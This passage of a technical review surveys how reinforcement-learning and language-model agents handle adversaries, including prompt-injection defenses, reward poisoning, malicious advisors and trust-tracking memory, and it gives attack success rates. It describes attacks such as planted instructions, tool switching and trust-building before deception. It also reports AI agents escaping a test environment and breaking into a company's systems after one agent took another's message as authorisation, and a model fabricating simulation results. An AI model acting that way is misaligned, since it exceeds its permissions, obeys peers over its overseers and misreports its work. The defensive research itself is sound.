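The most relevant test for security is the "friend or foe" task, from a published set of safety problems for reinforcement learning. The agent chooses between two identical boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. An opponent tracks the agent's recent choices and puts the prize in the box it predicts the agent is less likely to open. In a 5,000-round version without movement, an ordinary Q-learner, which ignores the opponent, ended up with about −20 per round, worse than the average of 0 from choosing at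 random. An agent that counted the opponent's moves, giving less weight to older ones, earned about 0, and a level-2 agent earned about 40.

The level-2 agent did this with a wrong model. It assumed its opponent was a Q-learner, but the opponent only kept a running average. In a second version, the agent had to cross a small room to reach a box and lost a point for each step. An agent that weighted a level-1 and a level-2 model also earned positive rewards there against the same opponent, although neither model matched it. A later section covers how far this tolerance for wrong models extends when the true attacker is not among the agent's types.

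Reasoning more deeply about an opponent does not always help. Two level-2 players each split their choices evenly between the two boxes and earned nothing from each other. A level-3 agent exploited a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a simpler level-1 opponent, because it overestimated that opponent's foresight. An agent that considered both models of its opponent gave most of the weight to the correct one.

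The game of chicken shows the harm from such a mistake more clearly. If both players yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, that player gets −2 and the other gets 1. If neither yields, each gets −4. WoLF-PHC, an established learning method for games with several players, made a level-1 agent yield, but a level-2 agent made WoLF-PHC yield. A 2026 revision of the paper adds LOQA, a newer method designed to influence how its opponent learns. The level-2 agent did worst against LOQA because it predicted that LOQA would yield. LOQA never did, and both got −4. The agent that weighted several models identified that LOQA would not yield, so it yielded and got −2, the best result available against such an opponent.

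Gallego and colleagues also compared their weighted agent with MBOM, a similar recent method, in matching pennies. In this game, the agent wins 1 if its choice matches the opponent's and loses 1 otherwise, and it averages 0 when both sides play perfectly.

| Opponent | Weighted opponent models | MBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Simple learner | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Learner that reasons about the agent | 0.86 | 0.14 |

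The agent gained most against the most sophisticated opponent, because it could predict that opponent once it had the right model. In a further experiment, an agent assigned two guards among three sites against two attackers, and it lost less by counting their past moves than an ordinary Q-learner did. In another, a level-2 agent outscored an ordinary Q-learner in a coin-collecting game that was too large for a table and used a linear formula instead. The results support keeping several models of an opponent, but all these games are small and the agent sees every move its opponent makes. A forger who acts once a month would give the agent far less to learn from.

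### Teammates who may be compromised

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, studied teams in which an attacker may take control of one member and make it do anything, which computer scientists call a "Byzantine" failure. The other members do not know whether an attacker has done this, or to which member.

Following Harsanyi, the model gives every member a hidden type, 0 for loyal or 1 for compromised, which stays fixed for the whole episode. A compromised member's actions come from the attacker's policy instead of its own. All members act at the same time, so none can see what a suspect does before acting. During training, Li and colleagues gave a 50% probability to a fully loyal team and divided the rest equally among the members. In a team of four, each member had a 12.5% chance of being the compromised one.

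The method uses probabilities for who is hostile but assumes the worst about how a hostile member will behave. Let θ stand for one assignment of types, π for the loyal members' policy, π̂ for the attacker's policy and V_θ for the team's expected return under that assignment. Earlier methods, as Li and colleagues interpret them, look for the policy that achieves

max_π Σ_θ p(θ) × min_π̂ V_θ(π, π̂).

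The minimum finds the most harmful attack for each assignment, and the sum weights the results by the prior p(θ). Game theorists call such a policy *ex ante* because it relies on the probabilities that held before play began. Li and colleagues replace the prior with the posterior, where H is everything the agent has observed so far:

max_π Σ_θ p(θ | H) × min_π̂ V_θ(π, π̂).

This is the *ex interim* policy, which the agent revises during play as its belief changes.

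In the payment example, an agent that kept using the prior of 2% would pay all three of the assistant's requests involving new accounts, because paying is the best choice at 2%. If the assistant is hijacked, that agent loses 300, while an agent that follows the posterior verifies the first two requests, ignores the third, and loses only 6. The *ex ante* agent loses more because it never revises its weights. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who planned in advance for every possible history would make the same choices as one who updates along the way.

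Li and colleagues prove that the *ex interim* policy weakly dominates the *ex ante* policy as time goes to infinity, meaning that its value is at least as high whatever the true types are. The theorem has these conditions:

- The number of possible types is finite.
- The prior gives every type a probability above zero.
- Agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always maximise expected value under them.
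- The attacker plays the most harmful policy available.

The proof relies on the belief converging on the true types, given enough evidence. From then on, the *ex interim* policy is the best reply to the actual situation, while the *ex ante* policy is still a compromise between situations that might have arisen.

The theorem does not cover the early part of an episode, when the agent has little evidence and one bad decision may be enough to cause the loss. It also relies on evidence that distinguishes the types, which an attacker can withhold for a time. Suppose the hijacked purchasing assistant first sends ten ordinary requests to existing accounts. The probability of hijacking then falls from 2% to about 0.003%. When the assistant turns to new accounts, the agent pays the first two fraudulent requests before verifying the third, when the probability is back above 3%. The agent makes this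 mistake because it assumes a hijacked assistant behaves the same way every day. Li and colleagues partly avoid the problem by training their teams against an attacker that learns over whole episodes and could learn to wait before attacking.

An agent can apply Bayes' rule exactly only if it knows its teammates' policies, which it does not once the system is in use. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate from an agent's own observations which members are compromised, using the true types, which are available during training, as labels. The attacker and the team learn together, but the attacker learns faster so that the team always faces an attack close to the most harmful one for its current policy. The resulting policies are generally somewhat random, since a fully predictable policy may be easier to exploit.

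The experiments used three cooperative tasks. In a matrix game, two players had to choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. In a foraging game, four players on a 12-by-12 grid gathered food that they could often collect only together. In the computer game StarCraft II, four soldiers fought three, and the attacker controlled one of the four. Li and colleagues compared the new method with five existing or adapted methods: two standard methods for training teams, one that assumes every teammate will act adversarially, one designed for corrupted observations, and an *ex ante* version of the new method without the belief. They also trained an ideal team that was told the true types.

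After training, they froze each team and trained a new attacker against it, once for every member the attacker could control. The *ex interim* team came close to the highest score possible under attack in each task: 50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft II. It did about as well as the team that knew the true types, so having to work out who was hostile lowered its score only slightly. Without an attack, it scored about the same as the standard methods.

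Recordings from StarCraft II help explain the result. In one of the standard teams, a compromised soldier walked away, two others followed it, and the last one was left to fight three enemies alone. In the *ex ante* team, the compromised soldier stepped forward as if to help, and two teammates misread this and retreated, leaving a badly wounded soldier exposed. The *ex interim* team kept concentrating its fire and sent healthy soldiers forward to shield wounded ones.

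Li and colleagues also tested random behaviour by one member, corrupted observations, and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all the attacks, the new method beat the baselines by a modest 5.81% in the matrix game and 5.88% in foraging, and by 25.45% in StarCraft II. The method coped with corrupted observations, which were absent from its training, because false observations do harm only by changing a soldier's actions. All the tests involved a single attacker and teams of at most four, so they provide little evidence about larger teams or several attackers acting together.

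### When the attacker falsifies the rewards

An agent can also learn from feedback that an attacker has tampered with. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies this problem for agents that learn "in context". Such an agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, trained in advance on many related tasks. On a new task, its parameters stay fixed and it adapts by reading a record of its actions and the rewards it received. An attacker who falsifies the rewards in that record can therefore mislead the agent long after training. Language-model agents have a similar weakness, and a later section covers how they track their trust in what they read.

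In the main experiment, the agent chose among five options 500 times. Each option gave a random reward around its own average, and these averages varied from task to task between 0 and 1. At each step, the attacker had a probability ε of replacing the reward the agent saw, with ε = 0.4 in most results. The attacker added a fixed positive or negative amount to each option's reward and was penalized if the combined size of these changes exceeded a budget of 3, which is large compared with the differences between the options' averages.

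Sasnauskas and colleagues further trained an existing model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to name the best option from a record of past choices and rewards. They trained it on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. In every round, the attackers adjusted how they falsified the records to reduce the agent's true reward, and the transformer practised naming the best option from the falsified records. They measured regret, the total reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

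| Method | Attacker trained against this method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Original transformer | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| Upper confidence bound | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust upper confidence bound | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Thompson sampling draws one possible set of average rewards from the agent's current belief and picks the option with the highest average in that draw. The upper confidence bound method picks the option with the highest plausible average reward. Versions of both methods designed for corrupted rewards still did far worse against trained attackers than the transformer that had been trained against attackers.

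However, when the attacker's changes were drawn at random within the same budget, the newly trained transformer had the highest regret of all six methods, at 38.7. This was well above its regret of 24.2 against attackers trained specifically to harm it, so those attackers had not found its weakest point, and its worst-case regret is higher than 24.2.

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the transformer learns a "corrected" posterior. An ordinary Bayesian agent infers the average rewards from the rewards it has seen, taking them as genuine. The transformer would instead infer the averages on the assumption that a familiar kind of attacker had altered some of those rewards. This would explain why it did well against attackers trained on other methods, with regrets between 23.8 and 29.8. The correction can work only if the falsified record still contains enough information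 to identify the best option.

The agent's performance also depends on which attackers it trained against. One attacker was itself a transformer that read the agent's past choices and adjusted its changes in response. It raised the regret of an agent trained only against fixed changes to 88.1. An agent trained against this adaptive attacker kept its regret to 37.1, but its regret without any attack was 21.3, compared with 13.8 for the other agent. An agent trained only against random changes had a regret of about 40 against attackers built for the original transformer, compared with about 24 for an agent trained against strategic attackers.

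The method also worked in tasks where each action affects the next state. In a small grid with two hidden goals, the new agent collected an average reward of 242 under an attack designed for it, while the original transformer collected 144 under an attack designed for that model. Without an attack, the original transformer did better, with 307 against 267. In a simple three-dimensional environment, the agent had to use images to find a box of the right colour. Under attack, the new agent collected 105 and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, collected about 84, even though PPO had 100 episodes of practice on each task.

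All this training requires someone to supply the best action for each practice task. In the five-option task, when Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of these actions with the second-best option, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

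## Language-model agents that track how far to trust their inputs

A language-model agent has to infer whether someone is attacking it from the text of emails, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents, whereas a game-playing agent can see and count its opponent's moves. Researchers disagree about which part of the system should maintain this estimate and how precise it needs to be.

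### Keeping the belief outside the language model

Papamarkou and colleagues keep the belief in a separate controller partly because a fully Bayesian language model would need too much computation. It would average its predictions over many possible settings of its parameters, and nobody has found a practical way to do this at scale. Existing models also depart from Bayesian updating. For example, the order of observations should not affect predictions when it carries no information, but tests have found that it sometimes does in language models. The controller's task is easier because it only tracks the few facts on which a decision depends, such as whether an invoice is forged or which fault caused an outage.

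The controller treats each message from a model or tool as a reading from an imperfect instrument. Suppose source i sends message z. For each possible answer y, the controller updates its belief r(y) by the rule

new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × p_i(z | y)^α_i

Here p_i(z | y), the observation model, is the probability that source i would send message z if y were the true answer. The system learns this model from records of past messages and outcomes. The exponent α_i is a reliability weight. The message counts in full when α_i is 1 and has no effect when it is 0. The controller can lower the weight of a source whose past messages pointed to wrong answers.

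In the payment example, a new bank account raised the probability of forgery from 2% to 17% because forged invoices are ten times as likely as genuine ones to list a new account. If a language model reports the new account and the agent gives that report a weight of 0.5, the factor of ten shrinks to its square root, about 3.2, and the probability rises to only 6%. The agent should verify in both cases.

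Papamarkou and colleagues admit that the observation model may be wrong. Messages are free text, they vary with context, and senders sometimes frame them strategically. A model fitted to past forgeries may misjudge new ones.

Papamarkou and colleagues also warn about correlated evidence. Suppose the controller asks the same language model three times about the invoice and treats the answers as independent. The probability of forgery then rises to 95%, and the agent ignores the invoice. If the model was only repeating itself, the three answers should count as one, the probability is still 17%, and the agent should telephone the supplier. Weighting each answer by one third would correct the error exactly. They recommend such reduced weights, regular recalibration against known outcomes, and handing the decision to a person when the controller's confidence is fragile. These remedies suit noisy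 sources better than hostile ones, because an attacker can behave well at first, as the hijacked purchasing assistant did.

The paper also answers several rival views. Some researchers hope to make language models themselves Bayesian. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that the system would still have to weigh consequences and choose actions at the level of the task. Others think that good prompts are enough. The paper concedes that prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that the lack of an explicit Bayesian layer holds it back. But it predicts that prompting will fall short as tasks grow longer and riskier. A third group prefers methods that need no explicit belief, such as worst-case guarantees or learning by trial and error. The paper responds that an agent needs a belief to judge whether more information is worth gathering. It argues its case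 without experiments and presents its worked examples as suggestions.

### How well language models update

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested the assumption that language models cannot do the updating themselves. They first checked whether models' stated probabilities were coherent by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair by someone's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, a model that gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative should be willing to pay 1.10 in total for a bet on each, but exactly one bet will pay 1, so the model would lose 0.10 either way.

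When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations, they found Dutch books in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This is a good reason for an agent that works across many sessions to store its belief outside the model.

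The next experiment tested updating by asking a model to identify one of eight fictional proteins from up to six measurements. The prompt supplied the starting probabilities and the formulas linking proteins to results. When models answered without reasoning first, they ended up giving the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent would. In one smaller example, Gemma gave 64% to a protein whose correct probability was 97%. With reasoning switched on, it gave exactly the correct probability.

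A harder version had no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and it reported made-up results. It assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came within two percentage points of the correct probability for every protein.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that strict controllers, which take the probability calculations away from the model, may no longer be necessary. They would still keep an explicit record of the belief so that it stays coherent across conversations and people can inspect it. This position is close to that of Papamarkou and colleagues. Filbry and colleagues' experiments leave out the part of the problem that an attacker would exploit, because none of the evidence was deceptive and the prompt in the protein task gave the probability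 of each result. A payment agent, by contrast, has to estimate for itself how likely an unfamiliar email would be if it were a forgery.

Two other studies found weaknesses in older models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B at first changed its internal beliefs by about the right amount but reacted too little to new evidence in later rounds. An agent with this fault would be slow to notice that a long-standing partner had turned hostile. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models updated in the right direction, but the order of the questions strongly affected the probabilities they gave. An attacker who can influence the order in which an agent reads its inputs might exploit this.

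### A written record of suspicion

Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, use a language model to maintain the belief in words. Their system, MMA-RAGᵀ, protects agents that search a store of documents and images, use tools and then write an answer. It adds a second language model, the trust agent, which has its own instructions and memory and inspects what passes between the main agent's parts.

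The design starts from a POMDP in which the hidden state includes whether someone has malicious intent. An exact belief b would follow the rule

new b(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) × old b(s)

The sum predicts the new state s′ from the old belief and the trust agent's last action a, using the transition probabilities T. The factor O then adjusts this prediction for the latest observation o. Nobody can compute this when the states include every possible document, tool setting and attack strategy. The trust agent therefore replaces b with a short written summary Φ and updates it by

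new Φ = f(old Φ, o)

where f is a single call to the language model GPT-4o. The summary lists warning signs, an overall threat level and the decisions taken so far. Because its length is limited, the total amount of text the trust agent reads grows in proportion to the number of inspections. If it reread the full history each time, the total would grow with the square of that number.

The trust agent inspects material at five checkpoints:

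1. The user's request.
2. The main agent's choice of action or tool.
3. The documents it retrieves.
4. The outputs of its tools.
5. Its final answer.

At each checkpoint, the trust agent can approve the material, remove the dangerous part and pass on the rest, or refuse and end the task. The summary helps it detect attacks spread over several pieces of text. Suppose one document announces a supplier's new bank details, and a later tool output mentions that the supplier's telephone line is out of order this week. Each is unremarkable alone, but together they suggest that someone is trying to prevent verification, which a checkpoint with no memory of the first document would miss.

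Singh and colleagues tested the system on 43,774 attacks, with GPT-4o also running the main agent. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Type of attack | Undefended | With trust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in documents | 76.5% | 15.7% |
| Text in images, read by a text scanner | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Text in images, read directly by the model | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Hostile requests | 59.0% | 4.1% |
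| Tool switching | 82.1% | 63.5% |
| Gradual corruption of the agent's reasoning | 48.5% | 8.9% |

The paper's headline result is a 6.5-fold average reduction in the attack success rate, but this figure averages the ratios for six categories, so small and easy categories count as much as large and difficult ones. Across all attacks, the success rate fell from about 66% to about 27%, or roughly 2.4-fold.

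More than three quarters of the attacks that still succeeded were tool switching, in which the attacker gives the agent a plausible reason to use the wrong tool. Singh and colleagues explain that the text of these attacks can look the same as legitimate reasoning, so even a full history doesn't help the trust agent tell them apart. For these cases they recommend fixed limits on tool use, which a later section covers.

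They also measured how much the memory contributed, using only the attacks planted in documents.

| | Final answer only | All five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 56.7% (inferred) | 56.7% |
| With memory | 43.9% | 30.3% |

With all five checkpoints in use, memory lowered attack success by 26.4 percentage points, which is good evidence for keeping a record. Two of the other figures are less reliable. Singh and colleagues did not measure the rate for a single checkpoint without memory, but inferred it from a theoretical argument that identical filters add nothing if they all see the same attack and judge it the same way. The experiment therefore cannot confirm that extra checkpoints are useless without memory. The complete system also let through 30.3% of attacks in this experiment but only 15.7% in the main results for the same category, and the paper does not explain the difference.

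GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded, except in the tool-switching category, where a fixed rule compared the chosen tool with the correct one. People checked 750 of the verdicts and agreed with more than 95% of them overall, but with only 85% for hostile requests, the category with the largest reported improvement. The trust agent also ran on GPT-4o, so the judge might have missed the same attacks that the agent failed to recognise.

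The trust agent barely affected the relevance of answers to 3,610 ordinary questions, but in a test with 100 questions it raised the average response time from 2.59 to 8.64 seconds. None of the attackers could see the trust agent, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could might write text to manipulate it. A later section covers such adaptive attacks.

### Weighing an advisor's advice

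Agents also take advice from one another. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. When another agent wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, the first took this as authorisation and ran the code.

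To study this weakness, Robinson and colleagues tested six language models as agents on 24 tasks. In four, the agent had to find a safe download among links that included real malware sites. In ten, it had to choose the best of several second-hand offers, one of which was a scam. In the other ten, it had to choose the one code change that safely repaired a program. GPT-5 advised the agent. It received the correct choice or the worst one, with instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

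Without advice, the models solved 71.2% of the tasks on average. Good advice raised this to 91.1%, and malicious advice lowered it to 30.6%. Skill at a task did not reliably protect a model from bad advice about it. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on the download tasks.

The models could often recognise bad advice when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal) before acting, and the ratings averaged 0.537 for good advice and −0.473 for malicious advice. The models therefore had useful information that they did not use when choosing an action. Robinson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training models to please users has made them too trusting.

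Their remedy is a "vigilance harness", a program around the model that asks it three questions in separate contexts. The first extracts the action that the advisor recommends. The second rates this action, giving a value v, without showing the advisor's arguments. The third asks what the model would do with no advice at all. The harness then updates λ, its trust in the advisor, in two steps. It first calculates an ordinary Bayesian posterior P, treating (1 + v)/2 as the probability of this rating from a helpful advisor and (1 − v)/2 as its probability from a malicious one:

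P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

It then moves only part of the way towards P:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ)

Robinson and colleagues set the step size α to 0.5. They estimated τ, the harness's confidence in the model's own ability, from the model's results without advice. If the advisor and the model recommend different actions, the harness follows the advisor when λ is greater than τ, and the model otherwise.

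If an advisor starts with a trust of 0.5 and gives advice rated 0.537, the average for good advice, the posterior P is about 0.77 and the new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.537 × 0.27, or about 0.57. A harness with a self-confidence of 0.7 ignores this good advice. It would have followed the advice if it had used the full posterior, so the caution comes from moving trust only part of the way to the posterior.

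If trust starts at 0.5, one piece of positive advice with rating v raises it to 0.5 + v²/4. A single piece of advice can never raise trust above 0.75, and it needs a rating of about 0.89 to raise trust past 0.7. This helps explain why the harness did better with good advice about code than about shopping. Good code advice had an average rating of 0.917, and the agents solved 83% of those tasks. Good shopping advice had an average rating of 0.645, and they solved 72%.

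| | Malicious advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advice, but lowered performance by 17.2 points when the advice was good. Its results with good advice were only 2.7 points better than with no advice, so it protects the agent mostly by making it ignore the advisor. If every failure counts equally, on these averages the harness beats an undefended agent only when at least 32% of advisors are malicious. Above about 39%, ignoring all advice would do better than using the harness. But installing a virus is worse than missing a bargain, and giving serious failures more weight lowers the share of malicious advisors at which a defence becomes worthwhile. With only 24 tasks, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

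The simpler defence was a warning in the prompt that the advice "can either be helpful or manipulative". It recovered 18.1 points under malicious advice, about half as much as the harness, but lost 15.6 points when the advice was good. For code changes, where bad advice sounded technical and plausible, the warning gained less than one point, while the harness gained 22.5. The warning did better in a supplementary test with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, because the models were worse at recognising harmful moves there. The warning also uses fewer tokens (the units of text that models process), so it is cheaper.

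The harness is sensitive to the trust threshold τ. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.2 for every model, success under malicious advice fell to 1.4%, far below the 30.6% of an undefended agent. This happened because the decision rule uses the rating v only to adjust trust. Advice rated −0.473 lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.44, which is still above 0.2, so the harness follows advice that its own model has just rated as harmful. An agent that maximised expected utility would instead compare the value of the recommended action with that of its own choice.

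An attacker could exploit the same rule at the normal setting by giving good advice first. After five pieces of good advice, each rated 0.537, trust reaches about 0.79. One harmful recommendation rated −0.473 then lowers trust only to 0.74, so an agent with a self-confidence of 0.7 would still follow the recommendation. The experiments did not test this attack because each advisor was either helpful or malicious throughout.

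A different update rule would make trust easier to lose. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) keeps two running totals for each agent, a for passed checks and b for failed ones, and sets trust to a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds a penalty ω to b. It can also give older results less weight over time. With both totals starting at 1, all results weighted equally and ω = 5, five successes raise trust to 0.86 and one failure then cuts it to 0.5. If a poor rating counted as a failed check, the patient attacker's harmful advice would not get through. However, the rule is unfair to honest but imperfect agents. With the same penalty, an agent that passes 90% of its checks ends up with a trust of about 0.64.

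### Memory that discounts untrusted sources

An agent with a long-term memory can act on false information weeks after reading it. Pranav Singh studied this problem in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), using a memory called Nous. For each fact, such as a supplier's account number, Nous stores a probability for every value it has encountered. When a source with reliability r states a value, Nous treats r as the probability of that statement if the value is correct, and divides the remaining 1 − r equally among the alternatives. It then updates the stored probabilities with Bayes' rule.

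Nous had no useful advantage in ordinary conversation. On 385 questions about three long dialogues, a memory that kept only the latest value did about as well, because people seldom contradicted themselves in ways that required weighing one statement against another. The advantage appeared in invented scenarios with conflicting statements, where a language model estimated each statement's reliability from its wording, with "I think" lowering the estimate and "confirmed" raising it. When confidence usually matched the truth, Nous was right every time, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. Nous was never right when the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant.

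An attacker can easily arrange the second situation. The estimator gave confidently worded false statements an average reliability of 0.96. Pranav Singh therefore added a limit based on where a statement comes from:

r = min(trust in the channel, reliability suggested by the wording)

Because the system caps its trust in web pages, confident wording can no longer raise a page above that limit. In a simulation, four trusted statements established a true value, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false statements through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The attack never succeeded against the capped memory, but 50 false statements always succeeded against memories that kept the latest value, took a majority vote or judged reliability by wording alone.

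The defence held at any volume for channels with a trust of 0.5 or less and failed above about 0.55. The formula explains this threshold. Suppose two account numbers start out equally likely, and four statements with a reliability of 0.9 support the true one. The odds in its favour are then 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Each false statement with a reliability of 0.6 multiplies the false number's odds by 1.5, so 22 of them are enough to reverse the belief. At a reliability of 0.2, each false statement divides those odds by four, because the memory treats a distrusted source as evidence against whatever it states, so repetition only hurts the attacker.

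This creates a weakness that the tests did not cover. By the same formula, an attacker could repeat the true account number through the distrusted channel, and after seven repetitions the memory would reject it. The safe level of trust also depends on the number of possible values. With ten candidate accounts, repeating a false one could get it accepted even through a channel trusted at 0.2. The reliability weights that Papamarkou and colleagues propose avoid the first problem, because a weight near zero makes a source uninformative without reversing its meaning.

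The cap also limits honest sources. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A supplier who really has changed banks but announces it only by ordinary email would have trouble persuading such an agent.

The system must also track where information originally came from. Pranav Singh assigned trust levels by hand and simulated an attacker who passed false statements through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. When the memory gave these statements the tool's high trust level, the attack succeeded every time. Similarly, a small coding assistant resisted a false claim from the web that a project had changed its database, but accepted the claim when a trusted tool repeated it. When the memory gave such statements the low trust level of their original source, the success rate returned to zero. This requires a label that follows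 each piece of information through every tool that handles it. Singh did not build such a tracking system, and considers it a harder problem than updating the belief.

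## Planning for the worst case instead of the likely one

The methods described so far estimate how likely an attack is, and a patient attacker can manipulate such an estimate. Worst-case planners do without it. They list what an attacker could do, and the agent takes the action whose lowest value over that list is highest:

max_a min_b u(a, b),

where a is the agent's action, b is the attack and u is the agent's utility. This is the maximin rule.

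Supporters of worst-case planning argue that averages understate the danger from an attacker who picks the bad case on purpose. Suppose a forger could alter an invoice in ten ways, nine of them harmless and one costing the agent 100. The average loss is 10, but a forger who knows which alteration is harmful will use it every time. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) give this reason for using a strict minimum, and add that the attacker sees more than the agent does. A defender with a good model of the forger would also expect the harmful alteration, but worst-case planning doesn't require such a model.

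The second argument for the worst-case rule is that it gives a guarantee without needing a prior. If the real attack is on the list, the agent gets at least the guaranteed value, whatever the attacker wants and however often attacks come.

In the payment example, the lowest value is −100 for paying, −3 for verifying and 0 for ignoring the instruction. The agent therefore ignores every instruction and never makes a payment, even if only one instruction in a million is forged. Its decision would change only if the values or the list of attacks changed. For example, if ignoring a genuine invoice led to a late fee of 5, the lowest value of ignoring would be −5, and the agent would verify every time.

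### When an adversary picks the probabilities

A robust MDP applies the maximin rule to a series of decisions. The agent knows only that the transition probabilities P belong to some set 𝒫, and it plans as if an adversary will pick the member of 𝒫 that is worst for its policy π. It looks for the policy that achieves

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} R(π, P),

where R is the expected return. A small set makes the agent less extreme. If the payment agent is sure that forgeries make up between 0 and 5% of instructions, the adversary picks 5%. Paying is then worth 4.5 and verifying 6.5, so the agent verifies.

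*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that the guarantee also applies to sets estimated from data. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the agent has at least a 95% chance of getting the guaranteed return.

For an arbitrary set, the problem can be very hard. A best policy always exists, but it may need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the adversary decides in advance which action is rewarded. Without memory, the agent can do no better than toss a coin every time, which guarantees a return of 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin once and remembers the result gets 4.29. Even calculating the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

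Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is "rectangular", meaning that the adversary chooses the transitions out of each state separately. The worst-case value v of a fixed policy then satisfies

v(s) = min_{P ∈ 𝒫} Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

To solve this equation, the agent starts with any guess for v and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so 50 rounds at γ = 0.9 leave at most about 0.5% of the original error. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. If the set is also closed, bounded and convex (meaning it contains every mixture of its members), some policy without memory is best from every starting state. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the contraction result to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

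Rectangular sets can make the agent too cautious. An aircraft that flies out and back in a steady wind has a headwind one way and a tailwind the other, but a rectangular adversary can give it a headwind both ways. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes this objection for problems where a few common factors drive many transitions, and proposes modelling those factors directly.

### When an adversary alters only what the agent sees

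The agent in a robust MDP always knows the true state. The model therefore suits changes in the world, such as worn brakes, better than it suits forged evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial MDP for attacks on observations. In state s, the adversary shows the agent some state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), for example all readings within a certain distance of the truth. The agent acts on ŝ, but the world moves on from s. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst attack satisfies

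V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

This is also a contraction, so we can calculate how any given policy would perform. Finding the best policy is harder because several true states can produce the same observation, and the agent must respond to all of them in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues use an example with three states and two actions to prove that a best policy may not exist when an adversary can disguise the states as one another. In the example, the agent can receive a reward of at most 1 per step, or about 100 in total with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

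| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To keep the 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always take action 1 in them. It must also take action 1 whenever it sees state 1, since the adversary can show it state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. But always taking action 1 earns nothing from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50, so no policy is best from every state. The agent may also need to act randomly, because no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin from all three states.

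This result depends on a demanding definition of "best" and covers only policies that react to the current observation. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) cites later work showing that a best policy exists when the probabilities of the starting states are known. For example, if the three states are equally likely, always taking action 1 averages 67, which is better than flipping the coin.

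Zhang and colleagues also limit how much an attack can cost. The loss is at most C × D, where D measures how much the agent's action probabilities can change when the adversary replaces the true state with a permitted false one. The constant is

C = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × (largest absolute reward).

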